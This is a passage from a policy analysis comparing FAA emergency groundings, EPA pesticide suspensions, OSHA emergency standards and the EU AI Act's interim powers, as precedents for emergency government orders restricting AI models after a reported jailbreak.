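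This kind of review would have done little for Anthropic in June. Anthropic mainly disputed the facts, and a judge who had to assume the government's version was true would almost certainly have found an emergency. A review of AI orders would need someone able to check the technical claim, at least roughly, and that may take longer than five days.

Certificate holders have two other protections that Anthropic lacked. A 2012 law called the Pilot's Bill of Rights requires the FAA to give them the releasable parts of its investigative report. According to the interim *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* that the NTSB issued afterward, the law also lets them challenge the emergency decision in a federal district court, which must review it independently and quickly while the order stays in force.

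### How often the FAA loses

The review rarely helps the certificate holder. AVweb counted 24 petitions from April to October 2000. The judge rejected six on procedural grounds, such as missing the deadline or failing to attach the order, and denied the other 18. Asked what circumstances would justify suspending an order, Fowler answered, "It would be hard to think of any".

At that time a judge could overrule the FAA only if it had abused its discretion. In 2003 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) adopted a somewhat less deferential test, which asks whether the emergency finding was appropriate. It also decided that the full board would not hear appeals from these rulings, explaining that five days left hardly any time for a second round. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) estimated that about 5 percent of the hundreds of petitions had succeeded by early 2011.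 AOPA was campaigning to change the rules, but a commenter on the opposite side also said that the FAA won the vast majority.

Most holders do not use the quick review. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) reports that holders filed 90 emergency appeals in fiscal year 2025, while the board's judges handled only 14 petitions against the emergency finding. It does not give the outcomes. In 39 cases the holders also gave up the fast timetable for the main appeal, presumably to have more time to prepare, even though an order that stayed in force would keep them grounded for longer.

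A low success rate could mean that the FAA seldom makes mistakes or that the test fails to reveal them. How the cases finally ended is better evidence. Of the 3,742 cases that GAO examined, all from before the quick review existed, the FAA dropped 170 and another 52 ended in a reversal, together about 6 percent. Another 322 of the 2,311 emergency revocations ended as suspensions, so the FAA had been right that something was wrong but had sought too severe a penalty. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1991) reports 52 emergency revocations of air taxi and commuter operators between January 1987 and May 1991, five of which were later overturned or reduced.

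These figures probably understate the mistakes, because some holders let a certificate expire or settle instead of contesting the order. They also give little information about the cost of each mistake. In 2009, the board found that the FAA's emergency order revoking the certificate of Air Trek, an air carrier, was unsupported, and it later awarded the company its legal fees. By law, such awards cover the cost of the case but not the business a company loses while it cannot fly.

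The FAA may also use the emergency procedure for convenience. A board rule generally stops the FAA from acting on events more than six months old unless it alleges that the certificate holder is unqualified. The FAA usually brings those cases as emergencies. Hassing argues in *Acting unethically?* that the FAA investigates for months or years and then alleges a lack of qualification to get around the rule. Hassing works for AOPA's legal service, which defends pilots, but GAO's finding of a 132-day median makes the charge plausible. A law on AI orders could avoid this problem by requiring the regulator to use the ordinary procedure unless it acts within a fixed time of learning the facts.

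### The 737 MAX after the first crash

The best-known case in which the FAA missed a danger involved its power over aircraft types. On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people aboard. An automatic system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

On November 7, FlightGlobal reports, the FAA responded with an interim order. This was an airworthiness directive, a binding instruction to everyone who operates a type of aircraft. It required airlines to add a procedure for handling the fault to their flight manuals. The planes stayed in service, so passengers' safety depended on how well pilots followed the procedure.

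About a month after the first 737 MAX crash, FAA staff estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing never fixed the system, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). The planes kept flying. The public did not see the estimate until a House committee released it in December 2019, after a second MAX had crashed and the two accidents had killed 346 people, according to Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019).

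Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA after both crashes, defended the decision at the hearing. According to Aerospace America, he said the agency had believed the November directive was enough. Boeing was also already working on a software fix, so the FAA's decision covered a matter of months, not the whole life of the fleet.

### What the estimate assumed

The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and that Boeing would leave the flaw in place. It also assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react correctly within 10 seconds, according to AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019).

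A rough calculation shows why the FAA might have thought it could wait. If each of the 4,800 planes flew five times a day for 30 years, they would make about 260 million flights, so 15 crashes would mean one in roughly 17.5 million flights. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, gives the previous 737 model's rate as one fatal crash in every 10 million flights from all causes. On these numbers, the flaw raised the normal risk by more than half, a large increase for one defect. But with only about 300 MAXs in service, the chance of another such crash in the next four or five months would have been about 1 percent.

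The result depends heavily on the assumption about pilots. If half of all crews failed to react in time, rather than one in 100, the expected number of crashes would be 50 times as high, and the chance of a crash in those few months would have been above 40 percent.

The FAA already had some reason to doubt the figure. By early December 2018 two crews were known to have faced the fault, on consecutive days in the same Lion Air plane, and only the first recovered. Assuming 99 out of 100 was a very large improvement on that record, even though pilots could reasonably be expected to do better once the directive had told them what to do. By the time the FAA grounded the MAX, industry officials put its record at roughly two catastrophic accidents per million flights, about 35 times the rate implied by the estimate. Their data were unofficial, and two crashes are a tiny sample, but the gap is about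 as large as a wrong guess about pilots would produce.

The FAA could have been more careful by calculating the risk under several assumptions about pilots and asking whether it would still leave the planes in service if its guess was badly wrong. Any estimate of the damage from a jailbreak will depend on similar guesses about what people do with it, and regulators will have even less experience to base them on.

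### The second crash and the long grounding

On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people. The pilots had the procedure from the November directive and still lost control. The House Transportation Committee (2019) noted that American airlines had lost one passenger in more than 90 million flights over the previous decade. Two crashes of the same new model within five months suggested a far higher risk.

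China grounded the MAX the next day, and European regulators followed on March 12. That evening the FAA still said its review had found no basis for a grounding. It grounded the MAX on March 13, hours after Canada did, citing refined satellite data on the crashed plane's path and new evidence from the crash site that suggested the two accidents had a similar cause. In testimony published by the U.S. Department of Transportation, the FAA later told Congress that "fact-based, data-driven decision making" had guided its response.

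The regulators disagreed less about the facts than about what to do before the cause was known. Chinese and European officials grounded the plane because nobody could yet rule out a common cause, while the FAA waited for evidence of one. Its earlier estimate had already alerted the FAA to a mechanism that could cause a second crash, so it had more reason than the others to act first.

The grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing rewrote MCAS, and reviewers then found further problems in the flight computers and the wiring. In August 2020 the FAA published its proposed conditions for the plane's return for public comment. It lifted the grounding order on November 18, 2020, and replaced it with a new directive. Before each plane could carry passengers, airlines had to install software that compared two sensors, separate certain wires, test the sensors, fly the plane once without passengers, and retrain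 pilots, partly in a simulator.

The order had allowed flights without passengers, so Boeing could move planes and FAA pilots could test the new software in flight. Other countries made their own decisions about the MAX. Europe cleared it in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023.

### Two shorter groundings

On May 25, 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine while taking off from Chicago and crashed, killing 273 people. The FAA first ordered inspections, which found cracks in the engine mountings of other DC-10s. On June 6 it suspended the aircraft's type certificate, the approval of its design. Investigators traced the damage to a maintenance shortcut. Mechanics had been using a forklift to remove the engine and its mounting in one piece, which could crack the structure that held them to the wing.

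The FAA ended the suspension on July 13, after 37 days, when it concluded that the design met its standards. Airlines had to inspect the mountings and stop using the forklift method. The FAA had in effect grounded a design because of a maintenance fault, but it could not have known this on June 6, when cracks were still being found and their cause was unclear.

European regulators let their airlines' DC-10s fly again in June 1979, but the FAA kept those planes out of American airspace until July. In 1981 a federal appeals court ruled that this part of the ban violated an international agreement under which countries accept each other's airworthiness certificates.

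The third grounding was even shorter. On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Everyone aboard survived. The panel, called a door plug, filled a doorway that the airline did not need as an exit. The next day the FAA grounded 171 MAX 9s with the same plug, but not those with a working door in that position.

Boeing had to revise its first inspection instructions, and the FAA studied results from 40 planes before it approved a procedure on January 24. Mechanics had to check the bolts, tracks and fittings around each plug, and an airline could return a plane to service as soon as it passed. Alaska Airlines began returning planes two days later.

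The planes were flying again before accident investigators reported, on February 6, that four bolts had apparently been missing from the plug. Inspectors could check that the bolts were in place on other planes without knowing who had left them out of this one. The FAA handled the broader worry about Boeing's factories separately, by refusing to let the company increase MAX production. If it had kept the planes grounded until it trusted Boeing's quality control, the order could have lasted for months or years.

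### Why these orders could end

In each case the FAA could eventually describe a safe aircraft in terms that a mechanic could check. The order then stopped applying to each plane once it met that description, so nobody had to declare the whole problem over. This happened sooner when the defect was narrower.

Such a check is easier when the fault is physical, but it is also possible for software. After the 737 MAX crashes, engineers could feed the new software a false sensor reading and see whether it pushed the nose down. They knew which input had caused the crashes, and a plane has a limited number of sensors, whereas the possible inputs to a language model are unlimited.

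An AI order addressing a narrow complaint could still work much like the MAX 9 grounding. Commerce could have told Anthropic on June 12 that both models would return once Fable 5 blocked the technique in Amazon's report at a stated rate. CAISI could have tested that rate in days. A wider concern about the abilities that the safeguards were meant to restrict would have led to a review closer to the MAX's, which grew as reviewers found new problems.

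Aviation regulators can also locate planes, because each one has a registration number and an owner and has to land at an airport, where inspectors can check it. A model that runs only on its developer's servers is even easier to fix, because a single repair reaches every user at once. But a regulator cannot inspect downloaded copies of an open-weight model or check that anyone has installed the fix.

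## Emergency pesticide suspensions and workplace standards

Farmers may still have stocks of a pesticide after its manufacturer stops selling it, just as users keep AI models they have downloaded. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can ban all use of a pesticide immediately, without a hearing. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can similarly impose an emergency rule on employers to address workplace dangers without first taking public comments. Courts can review both kinds of order immediately, unlike temporary drug bans, which they cannot review directly, so judges have had to decide how much evidence an emergency order needs.

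### How EPA suspends a pesticide

EPA must register a pesticide before anyone can sell it. The manufacturer must show that the product will not cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", a test that weighs risks to people and nature against economic and social benefits. The burden of proof stays with the manufacturer after registration.

If EPA concludes that a registered pesticide no longer passes the test, it can start proceedings to cancel the registration. The manufacturer can demand a formal hearing, and EPA assumes the process takes at least 18 months. Section 6(c) of the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act, the main pesticide law, lets EPA suspend the product in the meantime.

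For an ordinary suspension, EPA must find that the pesticide is an imminent hazard, which means using it during the cancellation proceedings would probably cause unreasonable harm. The manufacturer then has five days to request an expedited hearing. If it does, the product stays on sale until the head of EPA rules. The hearing must normally start within five days of the request. Once the evidence is in, the judge has 10 days to recommend a decision, and the head of EPA then has seven days to make it. EPA still expects the whole process to take about four months.

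For an emergency suspension, EPA must also find that it cannot wait for that hearing. The ban can take effect before EPA has told the manufacturer, and it stays in force during any hearing. It lapses after 90 days unless EPA has given notice that it intends to cancel the registration. EPA only has to start a full review by this deadline, so the ban can last until the cancellation case ends.

The manufacturer can sue in federal district court as soon as EPA issues an emergency order, and a user of the pesticide can sue only if a manufacturer agrees. The judge decides whether the order was arbitrary or broke the required procedure. Congress created this right in 1972. The law review note *Non-Reviewability of Emergency Suspension Powers* reports that, under the earlier law, a federal appeals court refused to review an emergency suspension because the manufacturer had not yet tried all its remedies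 within the government.

### Dow Chemical v. Blum

EPA first used the emergency power on February 28, 1979, when it banned many uses of two weedkillers, 2,4,5-T and Silvex. Both contained traces of TCDD, a toxic by-product that manufacturers could not avoid making. Very low doses of TCDD had harmed the offspring of monkeys and rats.

The evidence about people came from the forests around Alsea, Oregon, where nine women told EPA in 1978 that they had miscarried because of spraying. EPA sent their questionnaire answers to ten reviewers, mostly obstetricians and gynecologists, who all concluded that the information did not show that spraying was the cause. EPA then hired researchers at Colorado State University to compare six years of hospital records from the sprayed region with records from similar areas. They found more hospital-treated miscarriages per birth in the sprayed region, with a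 marked peak in June, two or three months after the heaviest spraying, but warned that "correlation does not necessarily mean causation".

Dow, the main manufacturer, sued on March 6. Judge James Harvey of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan heard four days of testimony in *Dow Chemical Co. v. Blum* (1979) and ruled for EPA on April 12.

The statute did not define "emergency", so Harvey compared the ban to a temporary restraining order, which a court issues to prevent harm while it prepares to hear a case. Other courts had held that an imminent hazard exists if serious harm is substantially likely during the year or two that cancellation takes. Harvey applied the same test to the three or four months that a suspension hearing takes. He told courts to consider five factors:

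- how serious the threatened harm is;
- how soon it would happen;
- how probable it is;
- how much the public would benefit from continued use during the hearing process;
- how much information the agency had when it decided, and of what kind.

Judge Harvey required little proof from EPA. The agency could rely on "inconclusive but suggestive" results, and to win, Dow had to show a "complete lack of foundation" for its conclusions. Dow argued that doctors in the sprayed region might send more women to hospital, and that the link with spraying depended on an unusual number of miscarriages in June 1976. Harvey agreed that some of the statistical criticisms called the study into serious question. But Dow had no data on how often doctors in each region used hospitals, and a more thorough study would not have been finished before the March spraying season. Harvey upheld the ban "with great reluctance"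 and wrote that he would not have ordered it on the same evidence.

An order can pass this test and still be mistaken. The test also favors the agency on timing, since Dow had about a month to find data that EPA had not collected.

The evidence against Silvex was even weaker, because nobody had studied its effects on pregnancy in people. EPA banned it because it was chemically similar to 2,4,5-T, contained the same contaminant, and was the product users would probably switch to. Harvey accepted this reasoning. A regulator that restricts one AI model should also look at the models its users will switch to. In June, Commerce restricted only Anthropic's models, although Anthropic's tests later indicated that GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws.

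### The dinoseb ban

EPA lost in court over its October 1986 emergency ban on dinoseb, a weedkiller in nearly 300 registered products. Studies had indicated that it could cause birth defects and make men sterile. Vegetable and berry growers in the Pacific Northwest sued in April 1987, with the agreement of one manufacturer.

In *Love v. Thomas* (1988), the Ninth Circuit held EPA's ban on the herbicide dinoseb arbitrary because the agency had hardly examined what growers would lose. The court did not fault EPA's evidence of danger. EPA's economists had about two weeks to assess almost a hundred crops and other uses, starting with the largest. They ran out of staff around peas and beans and never reached raspberries or cucumbers. For the Northwest, EPA relied on national figures, although it knew that growers there had a particular problem with black nightshade. Only dinoseb controlled this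 weed, whose toxic berries are about the size of a pea. The growers estimated their potential losses at $39.2 million that year.

The timing also counted against EPA. Its main reason for urgency was the autumn spraying of potatoes, but potato growers had finished by the time EPA published the ban. The Northwest growers would not spray until March or April, so EPA could have held a four-month hearing over the winter or left their crops out of the emergency order. The court criticized EPA for "suspending first and asking questions later", but added that it does not have to study every region first when people's health is in imminent danger.

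The trial judge tried to improve the order by letting the growers use dinoseb under 12 conditions, such as closed tractor cabs and a ban on women under 45 handling it. The Ninth Circuit threw this out because the statute allows a judge only to stay the ban or leave it in place. That left a choice between no dinoseb and dinoseb without the judge's safeguards, unless EPA changed the order itself. If lawmakers let judges narrow an order against an AI model, a court could restore the model's ordinary uses and keep the dangerous ones restricted.

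The manufacturers eventually gave up their registrations, and EPA let some Northwest growers use part of the remaining stock. The Ninth Circuit upheld this outcome in full in 1989. EPA never had to prove its case at a cancellation hearing, but it was probably right about the danger and wrong about how broad and urgent the ban had to be.

Farmworkers' unions asked the Supreme Court to take the case. They feared that EPA would stop using its emergency power if growers could sue months after manufacturers had dropped their own challenge. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition* agreed that the Ninth Circuit had misread the law on this point, but called the fear speculative. EPA did not issue another emergency suspension for almost 38 years, but this is weak evidence for the unions' prediction, because EPA had rarely used the power before the case and manufacturers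 often withdraw products voluntarily.

### Eleven years to an emergency

The next emergency suspension covered DCPA, a weedkiller sold as Dacthal that farmers used mainly on onions, broccoli and related vegetables. EPA signed the order on August 2, 2024. EPA (2024) called it the first such action in almost 40 years. The order, published in the Federal Register (2024), gives most of the history:

- 2013: EPA requires AMVAC, the only manufacturer, to submit safety studies, including one on thyroid effects in pregnant rats and their young.
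- April 2022: EPA starts proceedings to suspend the manufacturing ingredient because data are still missing.
- August 2022: AMVAC submits the thyroid study.
- May 2023: EPA completes an assessment of the risks to workers and people living near treated fields.
- April 2024: AMVAC tells EPA that it has stopped selling its last DCPA weedkiller.
- August 2024: EPA issues the emergency order.

The study found that a daily dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight disturbed thyroid hormones in fetal rats, while 10 milligrams did not harm their mothers' thyroids. EPA estimated that some workers were exposed to as much as 2.42 milligrams per kilogram a day. Too little thyroid hormone before birth can permanently impair a child's brain, and a pregnant worker would not notice the harm. The label allowed workers to return to a treated field after 12 hours, but EPA calculated that many tasks there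 remained risky for more than 30 days.

AMVAC was responsible for much of the delay before August 2022. A company should not be able to defeat a claim of emergency by withholding the data that would support it. But EPA also waited nine years before it moved to suspend the ingredient over the missing studies.

EPA's two-year delay after receiving the study is harder to defend. EPA spent about nine months assessing the risks and more than a year discussing possible safeguards with AMVAC. Food Safety Magazine's *EPA Immediately Suspends Use of Herbicide Dacthal With Emergency Order* reports that EPA had also suspended the registration over other missing data, and lifted that suspension in November 2023 after AMVAC supplied them. EPA's own assessment had indicated danger six months earlier. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Bans Pesticide Dacthal in Emergency Order Citing Health Risk* notes that EPA publicly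 warned farmworkers in April 2024, almost four months before the order.

EPA justified skipping a hearing by estimating that one would take about four months. If it had started an ordinary suspension in May 2023, the hearing would probably have finished that autumn, nearly a year before the emergency order. The delay therefore badly weakens EPA's claim that it had no time for a hearing, but not its claim that workers were in danger. Harvey's test concerns harm over the next few months, and farmers sprayed DCPA year-round, so in August 2024 another four months of use would have exposed more pregnant women. The order could well have survived in court, but EPA would still have failed to act on the danger sooner.

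EPA also used the time to assess the economic effects, which it had skipped on dinoseb. It found that growers of bok choy, kale and other specialty greens could lose up to 20 percent of their gross revenue, and that California growers of green onions and leeks had no registered substitute to spray before their crops came up. It expected almost no effect on consumers, since international trade would keep prices down.

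By May 2024 AMVAC had offered enough restrictions to satisfy EPA about field workers and people living nearby, but EPA was still concerned about workers who mix, load and spray the product. It wanted their exposure to be at least 100 times lower than the dose that had no effect on fetal rats, which allowed a factor of 10 for differences between rats and people and another 10 for differences among people. AMVAC's plan reached 98, but only if each worker stayed under a daily limit on the amount of product handled. Without the limit, the figure fell to between 32 and 41. EPA rejected the plan mainly because nobody could track how much each worker handled.

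EPA gave a similar reason for not relying on AMVAC's promise to stop selling DCPA. It could not enforce the promise, and farmers still had unknown amounts of the product. It therefore banned use as well as sale and let people ship leftover stock only to return it to AMVAC. An AI developer's promise is easier to check if the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can limit each account and a regulator can audit the logs. A promise to stop distributing an open-weight model would have the same weakness as AMVAC's, because people could keep using copies they had already downloaded.

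### Emergency standards for workplaces

OSHA sets safety rules for most private employers, but the process is slow. Congressional auditors reviewed 59 major standards issued between 1981 and 2010 and found that they took an average of seven years and nine months to issue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)* (2022).

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets OSHA skip most of the usual rulemaking process by issuing an emergency temporary standard, which takes effect as soon as OSHA publishes it. OSHA must find that workers face "grave danger" from a harmful substance or a new hazard, and that the standard is necessary to protect them. Neither Congress nor the courts have clearly defined grave danger.

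OSHA must replace an emergency standard with a permanent one within six months. This is much more demanding than EPA's deadline, which only requires the agency to begin its full review within 90 days. OSHA estimates that a permanent standard takes 26 to 63 months from proposal to final rule. It made five emergency standards permanent within a year, but all five date from before 1980, and Congress and the courts have since added steps to the process.

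In June 2021 OSHA issued an emergency standard to protect health care workers from COVID-19. In December it withdrew everything except some record-keeping and reporting duties, because six months had passed and no permanent standard was ready. OSHA had not decided that the danger was over. If a law limited an AI order to six months and the full review took years, the order would likewise expire, whatever the evidence showed by then.

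OSHA issued nine emergency standards before 2021. Three took effect without a challenge, and opponents sued over the other six. Judges blocked or struck down four of those six entirely and one in part. Only the 1978 standard for acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics, survived intact. This poor record probably overstates how hard the legal test is to meet, because opponents had the most reason to sue over standards that were costly or badly supported.

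The last of the nine, in 1983, tightened the limit on asbestos in workplace air. OSHA estimated that the standard would prevent 80 eventual deaths from exposure during the six months it would last. In 1984 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that OSHA should judge how grave a danger was, but found too little support for the estimate. It also doubted that the standard was necessary, since OSHA's existing rules already required respirators. OSHA replied that it could not enforce those rules without measurements of the air. The court said that fear of losing an enforcement case did not justify using "the most dramatic weapon in OSHA's enforcement arsenal".

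The necessity requirement can also rule out an order when companies are already fixing the problem. In 2006 two unions asked for an emergency standard on diacetyl, a butter flavoring that researchers had linked to severe lung disease in workers. OSHA later told congressional auditors that it might have been able to show grave danger. It said the need for a standard was harder to show because food manufacturers were already reducing or removing the chemical. A similar requirement in an AI law would encourage developers to fix a flaw before an order came, but the regulator would have to check that the fix worked.

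### The vaccination rule

On November 5, 2021, OSHA issued its most ambitious emergency standard. It required employers with at least 100 workers to make each worker either get vaccinated against COVID-19 or wear a mask at work and test negative every week. The Fifth Circuit stayed the rule the next day. Twenty-seven states and many employers had sued in courts around the country, so a judicial panel combined the cases and randomly assigned them to the Sixth Circuit, which lifted the stay on December 17. OSHA then promised not to penalize anyone before January 10, 2022. On January 13, about three days after penalties became possible, the Supreme Court blocked the rule in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA*. OSHA withdrew it on January 25.

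The Court ruled that the 1970 law did not give OSHA this power. It reasoned that OSHA may set "workplace safety standards, not broad public health measures" (Network for Public Health Law, 2022). The rule covered about 84 million people, and the majority saw it as a significant encroachment on their lives. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Sixth Circuit had concluded that the law let OSHA regulate a virus even though people also catch it outside work. Justices Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan dissented.

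More evidence about COVID-19 would not have changed the outcome, because the Court objected to the rule's scope. A standard limited to jobs with an unusual risk of infection would have been easier to defend.

### Why weak evidence won in one court and lost in another

The evidence behind the 1979 pesticide ban was arguably weaker than the evidence on asbestos, yet EPA won and OSHA lost. Much of the difference comes from the burden of proof. A pesticide manufacturer must always be able to show that its product's benefits outweigh its risks, so doubt about the Oregon study hurt Dow as well as EPA. OSHA had to prove both that the danger was grave and that its standard was necessary, so doubt about its estimate hurt only OSHA.

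How each agency described the danger may also have mattered. OSHA estimated the number of deaths, which judges could test, while EPA needed to show only that miscarriages were substantially likely. If judges reject precise estimates and accept vague ones, regulators have a reason to be vague. Lawmakers could reduce this problem for AI by requiring an estimate of the risk and stating how uncertain the estimate may be.

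Courts might now defer less to EPA on legal questions. Harvey relied partly on deference of a kind that *Loper Bright* has since ended, so his definition of an emergency would have to be justified without it. Balser (2024), in *The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (OSH Act)*, notes that courts may also re-examine what powers Congress has given agencies.

The June order against Anthropic, which relied on export law, would have faced much the same objection as the vaccination rule. Even strong evidence that the jailbreak was dangerous would not have settled whether Congress had given Commerce the power to issue the order. EPA did not face this objection in the pesticide cases, because Congress had written section 6(c) for that kind of emergency.

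## Interim measures against AI in the European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026. It can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also urgently order a restriction before opening a formal case, under a regulation it adopted itself in July. Like OSHA's vaccination rule, that emergency power may go further than the legislature allowed. The Commission does not appear to have used the power yet. Two earlier European cases, over a TikTok rewards program and ChatGPT, show how companies react when a regulator threatens or issues an interim order.

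### Requests under Article 93

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request three things from a model's provider, the company that puts it on the market:

- steps to comply with the Act's basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation;
- steps to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one;
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

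All three requests must be "necessary and appropriate", but only the request to reduce a systemic risk depends on an evaluation, so the Act sets a more specific condition for asking a company to add safeguards than for asking it to withdraw the model. A court might still expect an evaluation before a withdrawal request that concerns systemic risk, since the Commission could otherwise avoid evaluating a model by requesting withdrawal instead of safeguards.

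Under Article 92, the European AI Office, part of the Commission, evaluates models after consulting a board of national representatives. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Before requesting access or measures, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk during a dialogue about measures, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

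Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that ignores a request up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The model can stay on sale in the meantime, so a request offers little protection against an urgent danger if the company refuses.

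### The emergency order in Article 5(3)

Article 5(3) of Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 gives the Commission a faster way to act. The Commission published a draft in March 2026 and adopted the regulation on July 20. It entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

To issue an order, the Commission must find that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers. It must also make a prima facie finding, based on a first look at the evidence, that the provider has infringed the Act. The order can include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market".

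The prima facie standard is probably easy to meet. EU competition law uses the same phrase. In a 1992 case about the French television channel La Cinq, an EU court held that a prima facie finding requires less certainty than a final decision, and it faulted the Commission for demanding too much proof before acting.

It is less clear whether an order can apply to a model already on sale. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, asked the Commission to confirm that it can. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), he noted that the word "including" implies that other measures are possible. The Commission did not change the wording. The AI Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use. A company does this whenever it sells access, so an order to stop would plausibly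 cover an existing model. However, Article 93 lists withdrawal and recall separately, and Article 5(3) mentions neither.

The regulation sets no time limit on an interim order and provides no hearing or review. The Commission does not have to open a case afterwards. Unlike EPA's emergency pesticide bans, a European order against a model could continue without the Commission taking any further action. The regulation's safeguards begin only when the Commission issues preliminary findings, so a company cannot see the Commission's file before then.

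The regulation also does not specify what a company must do to get an order lifted. Perez found a similar gap in a survey of forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven had binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully specified when it could resume.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 94 of the AI Act provides some of the missing safeguards. It gives model providers the procedural rights that manufacturers and sellers have under an older EU product safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). Under Article 18 of that law, an authority must state the exact grounds for any order and tell the company how to challenge it. The authority must normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond before it acts. In an urgent case it can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the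 order.

BSA (2026), a software trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected that companies have no right to an oral hearing or an independent hearing officer, although both are standard in EU competition cases. CCIA Europe (2026), another technology trade group, complained that Article 5(3) gives companies no right to be heard and asked the Commission to add the rights in Article 18. Article 94 seems to grant those rights already, which weakens the complaint.

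However, the rights are less useful in an emergency. Article 18 lets an authority skip the advance hearing when urgency on health, safety or other public interest grounds makes one impossible. Article 5(3) allows an order on nearly the same grounds, so the Commission will have a good argument for hearing the company afterwards in almost any case urgent enough for an order. "As soon as possible" and "promptly" are also vague deadlines, and the Commission would be reviewing its own decision.

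A company can go to court instead. Recital 169 of the AI Act confirms that the EU's Court of Justice can review all Commission decisions under the Act. But under the EU treaties, suing does not suspend a decision. The company would have to ask for a suspension and show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. EU judges rarely count purely financial losses as irreparable. The company might do better by arguing that it would permanently lose its position in the market, as Legion LegalTech argued in its American lawsuit.

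Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company for breaking the AI Act or ignoring an Article 93 request, but does not list disobeying an interim order as a separate offense. The Commission might have to prove the original infringement, or repeat its order as a request, before it could fine a company for disobeying the order. It could not easily rely on periodic penalty payments either, because, as Uuk pointed out, both texts mention them but neither explains when the Commission can impose them or how large they can be.

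### A dangerous model may be a lawful one

The Commission can order interim measures only after finding an apparent infringement. A dangerous capability is not itself an infringement, but strong capabilities give a company additional duties under the AI Act, and neglecting those duties is an infringement. Under the Act's current text, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company whose model has "high impact capabilities" must notify the Commission within two weeks. Unless the Commission accepts that the model is an exception, the company must also test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

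A developer might test its model thoroughly, report the results and add strong safeguards, only for an outsider to find a serious jailbreak. The public may then be in danger, but it is hard to say which rule the developer has broken. The Commission could argue that a serious remaining danger is itself evidence that the company did too little to reduce the risk, which might be enough for an initial assessment. This argument is weaker the more careful the developer has been, so the power is easiest to use against careless companies and poorly suited to models that turn out to be more dangerous than anyone expected.

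Article 93's trigger suits that situation better, because the Commission can request safeguards after an evaluation without finding an infringement. But it must do the evaluation first, and the result is only a request. Article 82 of the AI Act lets national authorities require action on a high-risk AI system, such as software for screening job applicants, that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. The Act contains no equivalent power to issue orders about models.

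PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) notes that models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Until then, the Commission would struggle to find an infringement that would justify an order against one of them.

### An order only before proceedings open

Article 5(3) applies only "before opening proceedings", meaning the formal case that can lead to a fine. Uuk, who supports the power, called this limit "an arbitrary constraint". The Commission is likely to learn most about a model during a long investigation, when it has the company's documents and perhaps its own test results. If it discovered an urgent danger at that point, it would have no interim power under the regulation and would have to rely on a request.

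The limit also gives officials a reason to delay opening a case, because they could no longer issue an order once it was open. The drafters may have meant only to clarify that the Commission need not wait for formal proceedings. Even so, nothing else in the regulation provides for an order after proceedings begin, and the regulation does not specify whether an earlier order would stay in force.

### Who created the power

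The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, passed the AI Act. They told the Commission to write more detailed rules through implementing acts, which are regulations that put an existing law into effect. The Court of Justice held in 2014 that these acts can add detail to a law but cannot amend or supplement it.

CCIA Europe argues that Article 5(3) does that. According to its submission, the AI Act and the EU's product law give regulators interim powers over AI systems, which are finished applications such as chatbots, but not over the models underneath them. CCIA Europe asked the Commission to delete the provision, or at least require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. It also warned that an order against a model could disrupt many products built on it and might be unworkable for open-source models.

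Uuk sees the provision as a clarification that reflects the precautionary principle, the EU doctrine that authorities can act against a serious risk before the science is certain. Harm from a faulty model can also spread quickly to the many companies that build on it.

The text of the Act supports CCIA Europe's position. If Article 5(3) only clarifies an existing power, that power should appear in the Act, and the closest candidate is Article 93, which lets the Commission "request" measures. The Commission cited two legal bases for the regulation, one covering detailed arrangements for evaluations and the other covering arrangements and "procedural safeguards" for cases that can lead to fines. An order to take a model off the market is not part of an evaluation, and it is hard to describe as an arrangement for proceedings that have not opened.

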